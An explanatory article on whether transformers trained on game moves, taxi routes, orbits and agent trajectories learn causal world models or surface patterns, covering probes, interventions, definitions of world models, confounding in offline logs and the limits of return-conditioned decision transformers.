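# Do transformers trained on state transitions learn causal world models or surface patterns?

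## Transitions, trajectories and the models trained on them

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and outputs a probability for every symbol that could come next. Language models are transformers trained on text, but the method works on anything people can write as a sequence, such as the moves of a board game, a taxi's turns through Manhattan, the positions of planets week after week, or a robot's camera images and motor commands. Since about 2021, researchers have trained transformers on these kinds of records alone, and many of the networks predict very well. Researchers disagree about how. One view is that the network learns to represent the world behind the record (the board, the street map, the pull between sun and planet) and derives its predictions from that representation, which researchers call a *world model*. The rival view is that the network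 has learned many regularities among the symbols themselves, and these happen to be enough to predict well.

A transformer that has learned a causal world model and one that has learned surface patterns can behave alike for a long time, until something unusual happens. A driver who has only memorised which way to turn at each corner may not cope with a closed road, but one who knows the map will. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use such a network to control a robot or to learn some physics from it.

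### States, actions and transitions

Picture a world of six squares:

```
A  B  C
D  E  F
```

An agent starts on square A and has to reach square F. It can step up, down, left or right if there is a square in that direction, and it loses one point for each step. The *state* is the square the agent is on, and an *action* is a step in one direction. A *transition* consists of a state, an action and the next state, such as (A, right, B). A *trajectory* is a sequence of consecutive transitions. For example, the trajectory A, right, B, down, E, right, F takes the agent to its goal.

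Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward, has a standard formalism for such worlds, the *Markov decision process*. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) writes it as a tuple (S, A, P, R): a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics P(s′ | s, a), which give the probability of each next state, and a reward R(s, a). The dynamics of the six-square world are deterministic, so P(B | A, right) = 1. On a slippery floor, that probability might drop to 0.9, with a 0.1 chance of staying at A. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For example, right-then-down and down-then-right both lead from A to E, and the same things can happen from E onward whichever route the agent took.

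The *return* is the sum of the rewards still to come, which is −3 at the start of the walk. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Many authors count the reward as part of the transition, as Rawat does in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026). An agent often gets only an *observation*, which may hold less than the full state. For example, a camera image of a table leaves out whatever is behind the box.

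In an older use of the term in this field, a "world model" is a model that someone has deliberately trained or prompted to predict the next state, the reward and whether the episode is over. *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in this sense. The dispute about transformers is over whether a network trained only to continue sequences has formed an internal model of the world.

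### How a transformer predicts the next token

The symbols in the sequence are *tokens*. The *loss* is a penalty of −log p for each token, where p is the probability the network had given to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the total loss. The loss has no term for squares or boards. If a network learns to represent them, it is because doing so helped it predict the next token.

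The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what follows as a running sum, which they call the *residual stream*. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, writes one layer as two additions:

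x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the vector into a score for every possible next token, then turns the scores into probabilities.

The intermediate vectors a network computes are its *activations*. A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some fact about the world from the activations, such as which square the agent is on. An *intervention* edits the activations in the middle of a run to test whether the output changes as it should. *MURANO* (2026), a paper on software for such experiments, defines activation patching as taking an activation from a run on one input, inserting it at the same place in a run on another, and measuring the effect on the output.

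### What the sequence shows and what it hides

Anyone who trains a transformer on trajectories has to decide what to write down and which tokens to score. The choice changes what a later experiment can prove. Here is the walk from A to F in five formats:

| Format | The walk as tokens | Tokens that count in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moves only | right, down, right | all |
| States only | A, B, E, F | all |
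| Returns, states and actions | −3, A, right, −2, B, down, −1, E, right | the three moves |
| States, actions and rewards | A, right, −1, B, down, −1, E, right, −1 | all |
| Many tasks in one stream | A, separator, right, B, separator, down, E, separator, right | the three moves, plus any text from other tasks |

Board-game transcripts are the purest example of training data that records only moves. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a new disc flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its vocabulary had sixty tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. No token gives a disc's colour, and a square that turned black on move nine may be white by move twelve, so Othello-GPT has to compute anything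 it represents about the board from the list of moves.

The taxi models in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are trained on sequences close to this format. Each sequence gives an origin and a destination, then lists the turns by compass direction until an end token. The street graph has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The state is the pair of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million possible states. The sequence doesn't give the taxi's position after the origin.

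When the training data contains only moves, it also matters who made them. Vafa and colleagues made separate training sets from shortest routes, slightly perturbed shortest routes and random walks. Li and colleagues also had a second collection, of about 140,000 championship games. A network trained on expert play can lower its loss by learning which moves experts prefer. Random players have no preferences, so the main thing left to learn is which moves the rules allow.

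Adding some state information to the training data can improve a model's predictions considerably when training games are few. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) wrote each chess move as a starting square and an ending square (e2, e4). In some training runs, they also randomly inserted tokens for the type of piece being moved. They tested on transcripts without these tokens and measured perplexity, roughly the number of options across which a network's prediction is spread. The piece tokens cut perplexity from 23.6 to 15.9 with 15,000 training games, but only from 7.7 to 7.4 with 200,000. Given enough transcripts, the network could apparently get most of the benefit from the moves alone.

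The orbit models in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) learn from positions only, since planets take no actions. Each sequence describes one simulated solar system, giving the coordinates of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. The researchers turned each coordinate into a token by dividing its range into 7,000 bins. In Newtonian mechanics, the state includes velocities and masses as well as positions. A network could estimate a velocity from two successive positions, but no token gives a mass.

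### Three training objectives

Chen and colleagues designed the *decision transformer* for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything out. Each time step supplies three tokens: the *return-to-go* (the total reward still to come), the state and the action. Training scores the action alone:

loss = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | R̂ₜ, sₜ, earlier tokens)

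Here R̂ₜ is the return-to-go at step t. For continuous actions, a squared error replaces the log probability. At test time the user sets a target return, the network outputs an action, and the program subtracts the resulting reward from the target before the network outputs the next action. Chen and colleagues report that training the network to predict states or returns as well as actions did not improve performance. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the method a chapter, describing it as "return-conditioned sequence modeling".

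Decision Transformer opens with a shortest-path problem. The network is trained only on random walks on a graph, yet it produces optimal routes when the user asks for the highest possible return. In the six-square world, a table of counts would do the same job. The table would show what the agent did each time it stood on A with a return-to-go of −3. It always went right or down, because a walk that reaches F in three steps can start no other way. Repeating the lookup at each square produces a shortest route, even though the table doesn't record which squares are adjacent. A decision transformer may still contain a map, but its good routes are only weak evidence for one.

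The history in the input can also help a model in ways that have little to do with the world. When Chen and colleagues cut their model's context from thirty time steps to one, its score on the Atari game Breakout fell from 267.5 to 73.9, although the current state (several stacked frames) is generally thought sufficient for choosing an action. One hypothesis they offer is that earlier steps allow the network to identify which policy produced the recording, so the context would help it model the player. In a chess transcript, by contrast, the model can work out the board position only from the earlier moves.

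Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, worked at the same time on the same kind of data and scored everything. Training their *Trajectory Transformer* maximises

Σₜ [ log P(sₜ | earlier tokens) + log P(aₜ | sₜ, earlier tokens) + log P(rₜ | sₜ, aₜ, earlier tokens) ]

where rₜ is the reward. A state with N dimensions and an action with M dimensions become N + M + 1 tokens per step, with each continuous dimension cut into bins. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the contrast in the same place: all tokens for the Trajectory Transformer, actions alone for the decision transformer.

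The difference is the first term of the sum, which trains the network to predict what an action leads to. Janner and colleagues can therefore use the network as both a simulator and a policy, searching through predicted continuations for one with high reward. In their comparison of hundred-step predictions for a simulated body, the Trajectory Transformer's output looked the same as the real motion, while a conventional one-step model drifted into physically implausible poses. A network that does well on this objective can predict transitions more or less by definition, but a low loss does not show whether it uses a general rule or a large store of special cases.

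Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, put 604 tasks into one token stream. Their network, Gato, is a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters from the company DeepMind, and its training data mix Atari screens, joint angles, button presses, captions and ordinary text. A mask removes every token from the loss except text and actions:

loss = −Σₗ m(l) log P(token l | earlier tokens), with m(l) = 1 for text and actions and 0 otherwise

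Gato is therefore not trained to predict the next image, much as a decision transformer is not trained to predict the next state. Unlike a decision transformer, it also has no return-to-go. Reed and colleagues instead trained it on episodes that reached at least 80% of the expert's return, and they began a quarter of the training sequences with part of another episode of the same task to help the network identify the task.

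How much a successful probe shows about a model depends on these differences. Suppose a probe reads the agent's square from a decision transformer in the six-square world. The token for that square was in the input, and its vector was the starting point of the residual stream. Every layer only adds to that stream, and Elhage and colleagues note that information stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. The probe would therefore probably succeed even on a network that had learned nothing. Li and colleagues saw a mild form of this even with moves-only data, where probes on an Othello network with random weights beat a constant guess because some information about the moves survives random processing.

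Reading the current state from a model that was given it proves little. Probes are more informative when they target facts missing from the input. For Othello-GPT, that means the board, and for a decision transformer it might be the square the agent would reach if it went left. Gato is an intermediate case because its input in the block-stacking task includes camera images and the arm's joint readings but not the blocks' true positions. A probe that recovered those positions would at least show that the network had extracted some information from the pixels.

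### Where the question came from

The argument began with language models. Sceptics suspected that a network trained on word sequences learns only what Li and colleagues call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations with no causal model of whatever produced the text. This is hard to test on text because nobody can write down the exact state of the world behind a novel. Toshniwal and colleagues used chess, where the exact state is known, in a paper presented at AAAI in 2022. They gave the network the moves of a game followed by the starting square of the next move, such as f1 with a bishop on it, and checked whether the bishop could reach the ending square it predicted. With enough training games the predictions were mostly legal, which suggested that the network was tracking the pieces. This evidence came from the network's outputs alone. Later in 2022, the Othello work used probes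 and interventions to study a network's internal activations.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher and co-author of the residual-stream paper, raised the same question about agents in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems whose introduction appeared on 28 December 2022. Nanda asked how far agents trained by reinforcement learning model their environment, and how far each is "a big bundle of learned heuristics", meaning local rules that work in many situations and fail in others. One project he suggested was to reverse-engineer a decision transformer, starting with a one-layer network on the shortest-path problem. He cautioned that reinforcement learning was not his field. Others have since examined small decision transformers in grid worlds, but Gato-like agents are far larger and much harder to study this way.

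In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined one of the Manhattan taxi models. They argue that researchers should study *world modeling* rather than ask whether a network has a world model. By world modeling they mean the several capacities with which a network represents its surroundings, tracks its place in them and uses both to choose an output. A network can be good at one of these and bad at another.

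## What counts as a causal world model and what counts as pattern finding

Researchers need to say what would count as finding a world model, or world modeling. Often they don't, and then two people can accept every result in a paper and still disagree about its conclusion. Most definitions concern what happens inside the network, but one concerns only its outputs, and a few simple cases fit some definitions but not others.

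### Definitions that look inside the network

Three of the Othello-GPT researchers later wrote the most exact definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, start with a world W and an observation function α that turns the world into input data X. The network maps X to outputs Y. Now cut the network at one layer. Call the computation before the cut f₁, the activations at the cut Z, and the computation after it f₂. The activations contain a world model M if there are two simple functions, φ₁ from the world to M and g from the activations to M, such that

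g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every state w of the world.

```
      f₁        f₂
  X ------> Z ------> Y
  ^         |
α |         | g
  |         v
  W ------> M
      φ₁
```

Both routes from W to M must give the same result. In the paper's example, W is a living room, α is the camera of a robot vacuum cleaner, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan. In the six-square world, M could be the row and column of the agent's square. The function g is then a probe, and the equation holds only if g recovers the agent's true row and column from the activations.

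The requirement that g be simple matters because an unrestricted g could compute the state itself from whatever information about the input remained in the activations. Almost every network would then contain a model of almost everything. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore choose the permitted functions in advance, usually linear ones. They restrict φ₁ too. When nobody can describe the world mathematically, they accept functions that a person can describe in ordinary terms, which they admit is vague.

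Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could read M straight from the input. A decision transformer that receives the agent's current square as a token fails this condition for that square. An orbit model would also fail for a planet's velocity if a linear probe found the velocity in the network, but it was just the difference between two successive positions in the input. By a theorem of Floris Takens, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single number are generally enough to reconstruct the state of a smooth n-dimensional system, up to a smooth distortion. A probe could therefore find a faithful picture of the dynamics in a network that had only kept its input.

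A world model is *emergent* if no simple function can read M from the output either. If the training task is to report the agent's square, it's no surprise that some layer represents the square. ("Emergent" here has nothing to do with abilities that appear suddenly during training.)

Even a learned and emergent model might have no effect on anything. For a *causal* world model, M also has to predict some aspect of the output, including after an edit to the activations. If h is the function that picks out this aspect, the condition is

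h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

for some function φ₂, where the aspect must vary. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg illustrate this with a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single neuron followed the reviewer's mood. When the researchers fixed it at zero, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The mood doesn't settle which letter comes next, so this is a causal model but not a *causally complete* one, in which M would determine the whole output.

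Philosophers came to the same requirement from an older question about what makes something a map of a particular place. It is not enough for the relations among points on the map to match the relations among places, because with enough freedom to choose the relations, one can match a handful of pebbles to the towns of India. Nicholas Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, concluded that an isomorphism, or exact structural match, helps to fix what something represents only if the system uses it.

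Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, splits "use" into two tests. The first is causal sensitivity, which requires later processing to depend on the internal relation. Slight differences in colour between neurons might match something in the environment, but no process in the brain responds to them. The second is success relevance, which requires the match with the world to explain why the system succeeds at its task. Distances between states of a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Even if the frog's brain relied on the distances between its states, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches flies.

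Success relevance depends on what the task is, and a language model's task is hard to pin down. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had written about it yet. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital, but it would be predicting the likely next word, which is what its initial training rewards. This problem mostly doesn't arise for a network trained on random legal Othello moves, because predicting the next token well means predicting legal moves.

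Part I of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives a broader definition, in which a world model in machine learning is often an internal representation that simulates aspects of the external world, including its causes and physics. Part II, also from 2024, adds three criteria for representation, taken from the philosopher Harding: the activations carry information about a feature, they influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and they can misrepresent the feature. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the ripples meet only the first criterion because the pond doesn't use that information.

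The third criterion is useful for interpreting a model's errors. If a taxi model represents the wrong intersection, its illegal turns should be ones that would be legal at the intersection it represents. Beckmann and colleagues trace many of their model's errors to this kind of misrepresentation.

Yildirim and Paul (2024), whom Williams quotes, come close to all these views when they define world models as "structure-preserving, behaviorally efficacious representations" of things and processes in the real world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require less structure. Their M needs to represent only the present state, and they leave the effects of actions to later work.

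### A definition that looks only at outputs

For the Manhattan taxis, Vafa and colleagues instead treat the world as a *finite automaton*, which has finitely many states and a fixed rule that gives the next state for each action. A network recovers the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the same continuations as the automaton, of any length. Because a network gives every token some probability, "accepts" has to mean "gives a probability above a chosen threshold".

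The network must therefore allow the same continuations after any histories that end in the same state, such as right-then-down and down-then-right. It must also distinguish between states that allow different continuations. Vafa and colleagues turned both requirements into tests for the taxi models.

This definition requires no probe and no argument about which functions are simple. Its weakness is that outputs don't show how a network produced them. A network might pass without having anything we would want to call a model. It might also fail despite having a good internal map, if it sometimes loses track of its position on that map. Beckmann and colleagues believe this happened with the taxis.

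### Two senses of "causal"

Papers use "causal world model" to mean two things. The first is *causal use*, which means that the representation helps cause the network's output, so changing the represented state changes the output in the way the new state requires. The second could be called *causal content*, which means that the representation captures what would happen in the world if an agent took one action or another.

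The same account of causation applies to causal use and causal content. As Millière and Buckner explain it, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. For causal use, X is a vector inside the network and Y is the network's output, while for causal content, X is an action and Y is the next state of the world. Researchers can therefore establish causal use by editing activations without learning anything about causal content.

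Suppose a walker in the six-square world steps right from square A three times out of four and down otherwise. Researchers train a transformer on the squares alone, with no record of the moves. The network represents the current square and predicts the next one correctly, giving B a probability of 0.75 and D a probability of 0.25 when the walker is on A. When the researchers overwrite A with F in the activations, the predictions switch to the neighbours of F, in the proportions that the walker usually chose there. This clearly shows that the network uses its representation of the current square causally.

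But ask the network what would happen if the agent stepped down from A. The right answer is D, with certainty. The network has no place to enter the action and still gives B a probability of 0.75. It has learned the average

P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a)

where π(a | s) is the walker's habit of choosing action a on square s. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, makes the same point about video prediction. A model that does not take the current action as input averages over the behaviour in its data, which limits its value for planning. If the walker changed its habits, the network's forecasts would be wrong although no square had moved.

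A policy network, which is trained to output only actions, may need to represent the agent's square to choose a move, and a researcher could confirm this by editing that representation. That wouldn't show that the network represents where the move leads.

In *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, Kim (2026) includes causal content in the definition of a world model, meaning that when an agent acts, the internal state must reflect the consequences. Kim also distinguishes states that are good for prediction from states that are good for control. A representation can predict future observations accurately and still fail to distinguish two situations in which the agent should act differently. By Kim's definition, the network trained on squares alone has at best part of a world model. Under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions, a network could have a causal world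 model without any causal content.

A direct test for causal content would set the state represented in the activations, feed in an action, and check which state the network represents next. Beckmann and colleagues did this with the streets of Manhattan. This test is more demanding than changing the represented state and checking the next token, and fewer papers include it.

### Four kinds of pattern finding

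The rival hypothesis needs a definition just as badly. "Surface statistics", "memorisation", "shortcuts" and "heuristics" often appear as if they were one thing, but they lie along a range, and the far end of it looks a lot like a world model. Suppose a network sees only the moves of walks that start on A in the six-square world:

| What the network relies on | Example | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
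| Memorised sequences | It has stored "right, down, right" whole and completes it | On any walk it has not stored |
| Short-context statistics | After "right, right", the next move is never right | When older moves matter |
| A bag of heuristics | "A second step left in a row is illegal", plus rules that override this in some cases | Where no rule applies or the wrong rule wins |
| An exact shortcut | Rights minus lefts give the column; downs minus ups give the row | Nowhere, if every recorded move is legal |

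The heuristic in the table is correct when the agent's first step left starts from the middle column and wrong when it starts from the right-hand column. A second rule, triggered by two recent steps right, would correct some of the errors. With a few hundred rules like these, a network could be accurate on nearly every training game and still fail on unusual positions. Researchers have looked for such a collection of rules in Othello-GPT.

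The exact shortcut is different because it always works. It computes the current square without tracking the squares in between, so someone who takes "world model" to mean a step-by-step simulation would call it a trick. But a network that used it correctly would still recover the automaton. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions, the network's row and column would not count as *learned*, because adding and subtracting tokens is a linear operation on the input. The six-square world is too easy to be much of a test. Othello has no such formula, because the discs that a move flips depend on the discs around it at the time.

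The shortcut also depends on a step left always changing the agent's column. If the agent could bump into a wall and stay where it was, the subtraction would sometimes give the wrong answer.

### A giant table and a list of legal moves

Complete memorisation is harder to classify. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to anything anyone could say. Millière and Buckner use it as the null hypothesis for language models. A Blockhead for the six-square world would need a large table, even though the world has only six squares. If walks needn't stop at F, there are 5,741 different ten-step walks from A and more than 38 million twenty-step ones. A table that stores the legal next moves for every walk matches the automaton on every continuation up to the length it covers.

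So a complete table passes the test on outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg consider this a reason to look inside the network. They point out that a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say the program had a model of the game.

But their main equation alone does not exclude the table. Suppose the table has one unit for each walk, which switches on only for that walk. A linear probe has a separate weight for every unit, so it can assign the right square to each walk and satisfy the equation. The mapping from walks to squares is then in the probe's weights, not in the table. One of their suggested checks, which follows earlier work by Hewitt and Liang, detects this by replacing f₁ with a random function and testing whether an equally simple probe still succeeds. Here it would, because it makes no difference which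 unit stands for which walk. A probe trained on half the walks would also fail on the other half, because the units for those walks would never have switched on during training. A probe's accuracy on its own training examples is therefore nearly worthless as evidence.

Another awkward case is a network that tracks only which moves are legal right now. In the six-square world that would be enough, because every square allows a different set of moves. It would not be enough if the world had a fourth column, because the two middle squares of the top row would both allow left, right and down. The agent could take one step left from one of them and two from the other, so a network that merged these squares would get the next move right but could get the one after that wrong.

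Such a network does not recover the automaton, because that requires agreeing with it on continuations of every length. Its list of legal moves would not be emergent either, since the output already shows which moves have a high probability. A probe that found the list might only be detecting the output that the network is about to produce. In board games, more informative targets are facts that can't be inferred from the next move alone, such as the colour of a disc in a far corner.

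Real networks fall somewhere between the two. Beckmann and colleagues sorted 4,516 Manhattan intersections by their legal turns and got 104 groups. A network that always identified the right group could output a legal turn without identifying the intersection. During training, the taxi model learned to separate the groups before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections, and much of the grouping remained afterwards. Evidence that a network groups states by their legal moves therefore doesn't show that these groups are all it represents.

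### Whether a network can do both

A network can use both a world model and surface patterns. It can predict some moves from its representation of the board and others from stored rules. It can also combine the two in a single prediction, with a bag of heuristics that works out the board and a later layer that chooses a move from it. The two exclude each other only as complete explanations of the same output. For example, if a stored rule about the last three tokens fully explains a move, then the represented board didn't produce it.

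Real networks rarely satisfy equations exactly, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept good approximations. They treat an approximate fit as evidence of a world model that explains only part of what the network does. They also describe *local* world models, which operate only for some states of the world. They suspect that a general-purpose system may only ever have local ones.

In one well-documented case, networks both memorised answers and calculated them midway through training. Millière and Buckner recount how Nanda and colleagues trained small transformers on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. The networks first memorised the training examples. They then developed a general method, which represents numbers as rotations and combines them, while still retaining the memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, which penalises large weights, removed the memorised part, and performance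 on new sums improved abruptly.

The example suggests that training can push a network from patterns towards rules. Millière and Buckner cite Jacob Andreas's argument for why this might happen more widely, which is that storing "the primes below 20" takes less room than storing 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 by rote. But the data have to contain enough information about the world, and the remaining errors have to add enough to the training loss to favour a better representation, and neither is guaranteed. If a network's heuristics already handle 99.9% of the positions it sees, learning the rules would improve its performance very little, so a finding about one network or dataset may not hold for another.

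### The argument in premises

The claim that a transformer has learned a causal world model then depends on six premises:

1. **The state is decodable.** A probe can read the world state from the network's activations, on trajectories that the probe was not trained on.
2. **The decoder is not doing the work.** The probe is simple, and an equally simple one does much worse on the raw input or on the activations of an untrained network.
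3. **The network uses the state.** An edit to the represented state changes the output in the way the new state requires.
4. **The network updates the state by a general rule.** After each action, the represented state changes as the world would, including in situations that the training data rarely contain.
5. **The whole is coherent.** The represented states and transitions fit together into one world, and the network treats different histories that lead to the same state alike.
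6. **The knowledge supports new tasks.** When the network has to learn something else about the same world, it draws on the same state and rules.

The first three premises roughly match Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions and establish causal use. The fourth is the first to concern causal content. The fifth is automaton recovery if it is taken strictly and judged by outputs alone. The sixth is stricter than most of the definitions, and a network could fail it even if it represented the board perfectly. Evidence for one premise does not establish the next, because a representation can be easy to read but never used, or used constantly but based on a patchwork of rules.

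## What recorded transitions can reveal about cause and effect

A network can learn what actions do only if its training data contain that information. Sometimes counting transitions is enough to find it. Suppose a log gives the agent's square at every step on the slippery floor of the six-square world, and the agent has tried every action on every square many times. The share of attempts to move right from A that end on B will approach P(B | A, right) = 0.9, whatever led the agent to choose that action.

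Counting fails if the agent never tried some action on some square, because the log has no evidence about what that action does there. It also fails if the log leaves out something that influenced both the agent's choice and what happened next. More recordings of the same kind won't fix either problem.

### When the driver knew more than the log

Suppose a taxi driver listens to the traffic news each morning and then chooses between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge has a traffic jam on 300 of 1,000 mornings. The driver takes the tunnel on 90% of those mornings and on 10% of the others. A single taxi doesn't affect whether the bridge jams. A log records the route and, later, whether the bridge had a jam, but not the news.

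| Route | Jam on the bridge | No jam | Share with a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel | 270 | 70 | 79% |
| Bridge | 30 | 630 | 5% |

A network that fitted this log perfectly would give a jam a probability of 0.79 after the token "tunnel", which is a correct forecast for this driver. But if someone chose the route by tossing a coin, the bridge would have a jam 30% of the time whichever route the coin picked. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, P(jam | tunnel) = 0.79 but P(jam | do(tunnel)) = 0.3, where "do" means that someone sets the action from outside, regardless of its usual causes. The jam is a *confounder* because it influences the driver's choice through the news and also determines the bridge state recorded in the log. A planner that relied on the network to keep the bridge clear would send every taxi over the bridge, because the network predicts fewer jams after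 that choice.

If the log included the news, the problem would disappear, because the route gives no further information about the jam once the news is known. A log with only the two columns is equally consistent with the false explanation that taxis entering the tunnel cause jams on the bridge.

This kind of confounding requires a hidden fact that the recorded agent could act on. The random Othello games don't have one, since a random player knows nothing that the list of moves leaves out. Expert chess players have hidden plans, but a plan only affects which move a player chooses, not where that move puts the piece. Recordings of people operating robots are more vulnerable to confounding, because the operator may see things that the robot's camera misses.

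### Taking one's own actions as evidence

The error gets worse when a network chooses the routes itself instead of predicting the driver's choices. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on the prize's location, learns that the chosen box always contains the prize.

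Now the model has to choose a box. Nothing in its input indicates the right one, so it picks each with probability 1/2. It then predicts a prize with probability 1, whichever box it picked, when the correct probability is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. The model treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, which only an expert's choice would be.

Their second example is a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The recorded expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. At the start, each arm has a 0.2 chance of being the best. Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an expert's, Bayes' rule gives these weights:

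- arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03
- any one of the other arms is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The model's probability that arm 3 is best rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 4 × 0.015), or 0.33, even though the pull lost. If the model treats the pull as an intervention, the factors 0.6 and 0.1 drop out and the probability falls to 0.08.

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times, for twenty rounds each time. The version that counted its own pulls as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs. In one of them, it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. The version that treated pulls as interventions was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

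Their remedy is to have an expert present during training. The model chooses an action, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the loss depends on the probability the model gave the expert's action. A fixed set of recordings can't replace the expert, because once the model's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have followed. Another recording that starts with the model's action may come from a task in which the hidden facts were different. Ortega and colleagues left the offline case as an open problem.

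Self-delusion does little harm when the observations soon reveal the hidden fact. Some of Gato's training sequences begin with extra episodes, which may help reveal it.

### High returns and luck

Asking a decision transformer for a high return causes a related problem, even if the log contains everything the recorded agent knew. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows this with three actions that the recorded agent took equally often. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. A small gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The third action is also a gamble with a negative average reward, and it never gives exactly 1.

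Suppose the log has 200 plays of each action. Of the 300 plays that returned 1, 200 were safe and 100 were lucky gambles. A network asked for a return of 1 imitates this mixture, so it gambles a third of the time. Its average return is

(2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5) = −0.17

The 100 plays in which the small gamble lost 6 don't affect the choice at all, because they have a different return.

Asking for a higher return can lead to a worse average result. Suppose another bet pays 10 one time in a hundred and loses 1 otherwise. Every recording with a return of 10 contains that bet, so a network asked for 10 will always make it and will average −0.89.

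The log contains enough information to identify the safe action as the best one, because averaging the returns for each action would show this. Choosing well requires estimating the expected return of each action, but the decision transformer estimates the probability of an action given the return.

Paster and colleagues prove when conditioning on a goal works, assuming unlimited data and a network that fits them perfectly. A network can reliably reach a goal z that occurs in the data if and only if

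P(sₜ | earlier states and actions) = P(sₜ | earlier states and actions, the trajectory reached z)

Knowing that a trajectory reached the goal must not give any extra information about how the world responded to the actions. A return of 1 from the small gamble violates this condition because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups in such a way that a trajectory's group doesn't help to predict the next state. It then replaces each trajectory's return with an average for its group. In the gambling task, a good grouping puts all plays of the same action together, so every small gamble gets the label −2.5, including the lucky ones. They compared ESPER with return conditioning and with CQL, a method that estimates the value of each action. The best possible average score on each task is 1:

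| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random-acting opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The usual benchmarks had not exposed this fault because chance plays little part in Atari games or simulated walking. A decision transformer's choices are weak evidence of what it represents, whether they are good routes that suggest it has a map or bad bets that suggest it has no representation of the odds.

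### Learning to experiment from recordings

Pearl has argued that a system which only fits observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues reply in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) that the data may include somebody else's experiments. A student who reads a lab notebook hasn't intervened on anything, but the notebook records interventions and their results.

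One experiment used five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in each episode. An agent had five steps to set variables and watch how the others changed. It then had to make one named variable as large as possible. A network with a transformer as its memory was trained only to imitate recordings of an expert that set each variable in turn, worked out the links and chose the best action.

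In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, the strongest influence on E came from D or passed through it. The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices also matched the expert's better than four simpler strategies did, including one that repeated whichever experiment had given the highest value and two that relied on correlations. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

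This is consistent with the prize-and-frog example because the two experts knew different things. The expert with the boxes knew the answer in advance, while the expert with the five variables began with a fixed routine. Its early choices therefore gave no information about the links, and its later choices depended on results that were also in the sequence. Besides watching, the network also had to run its own experiments at test time.

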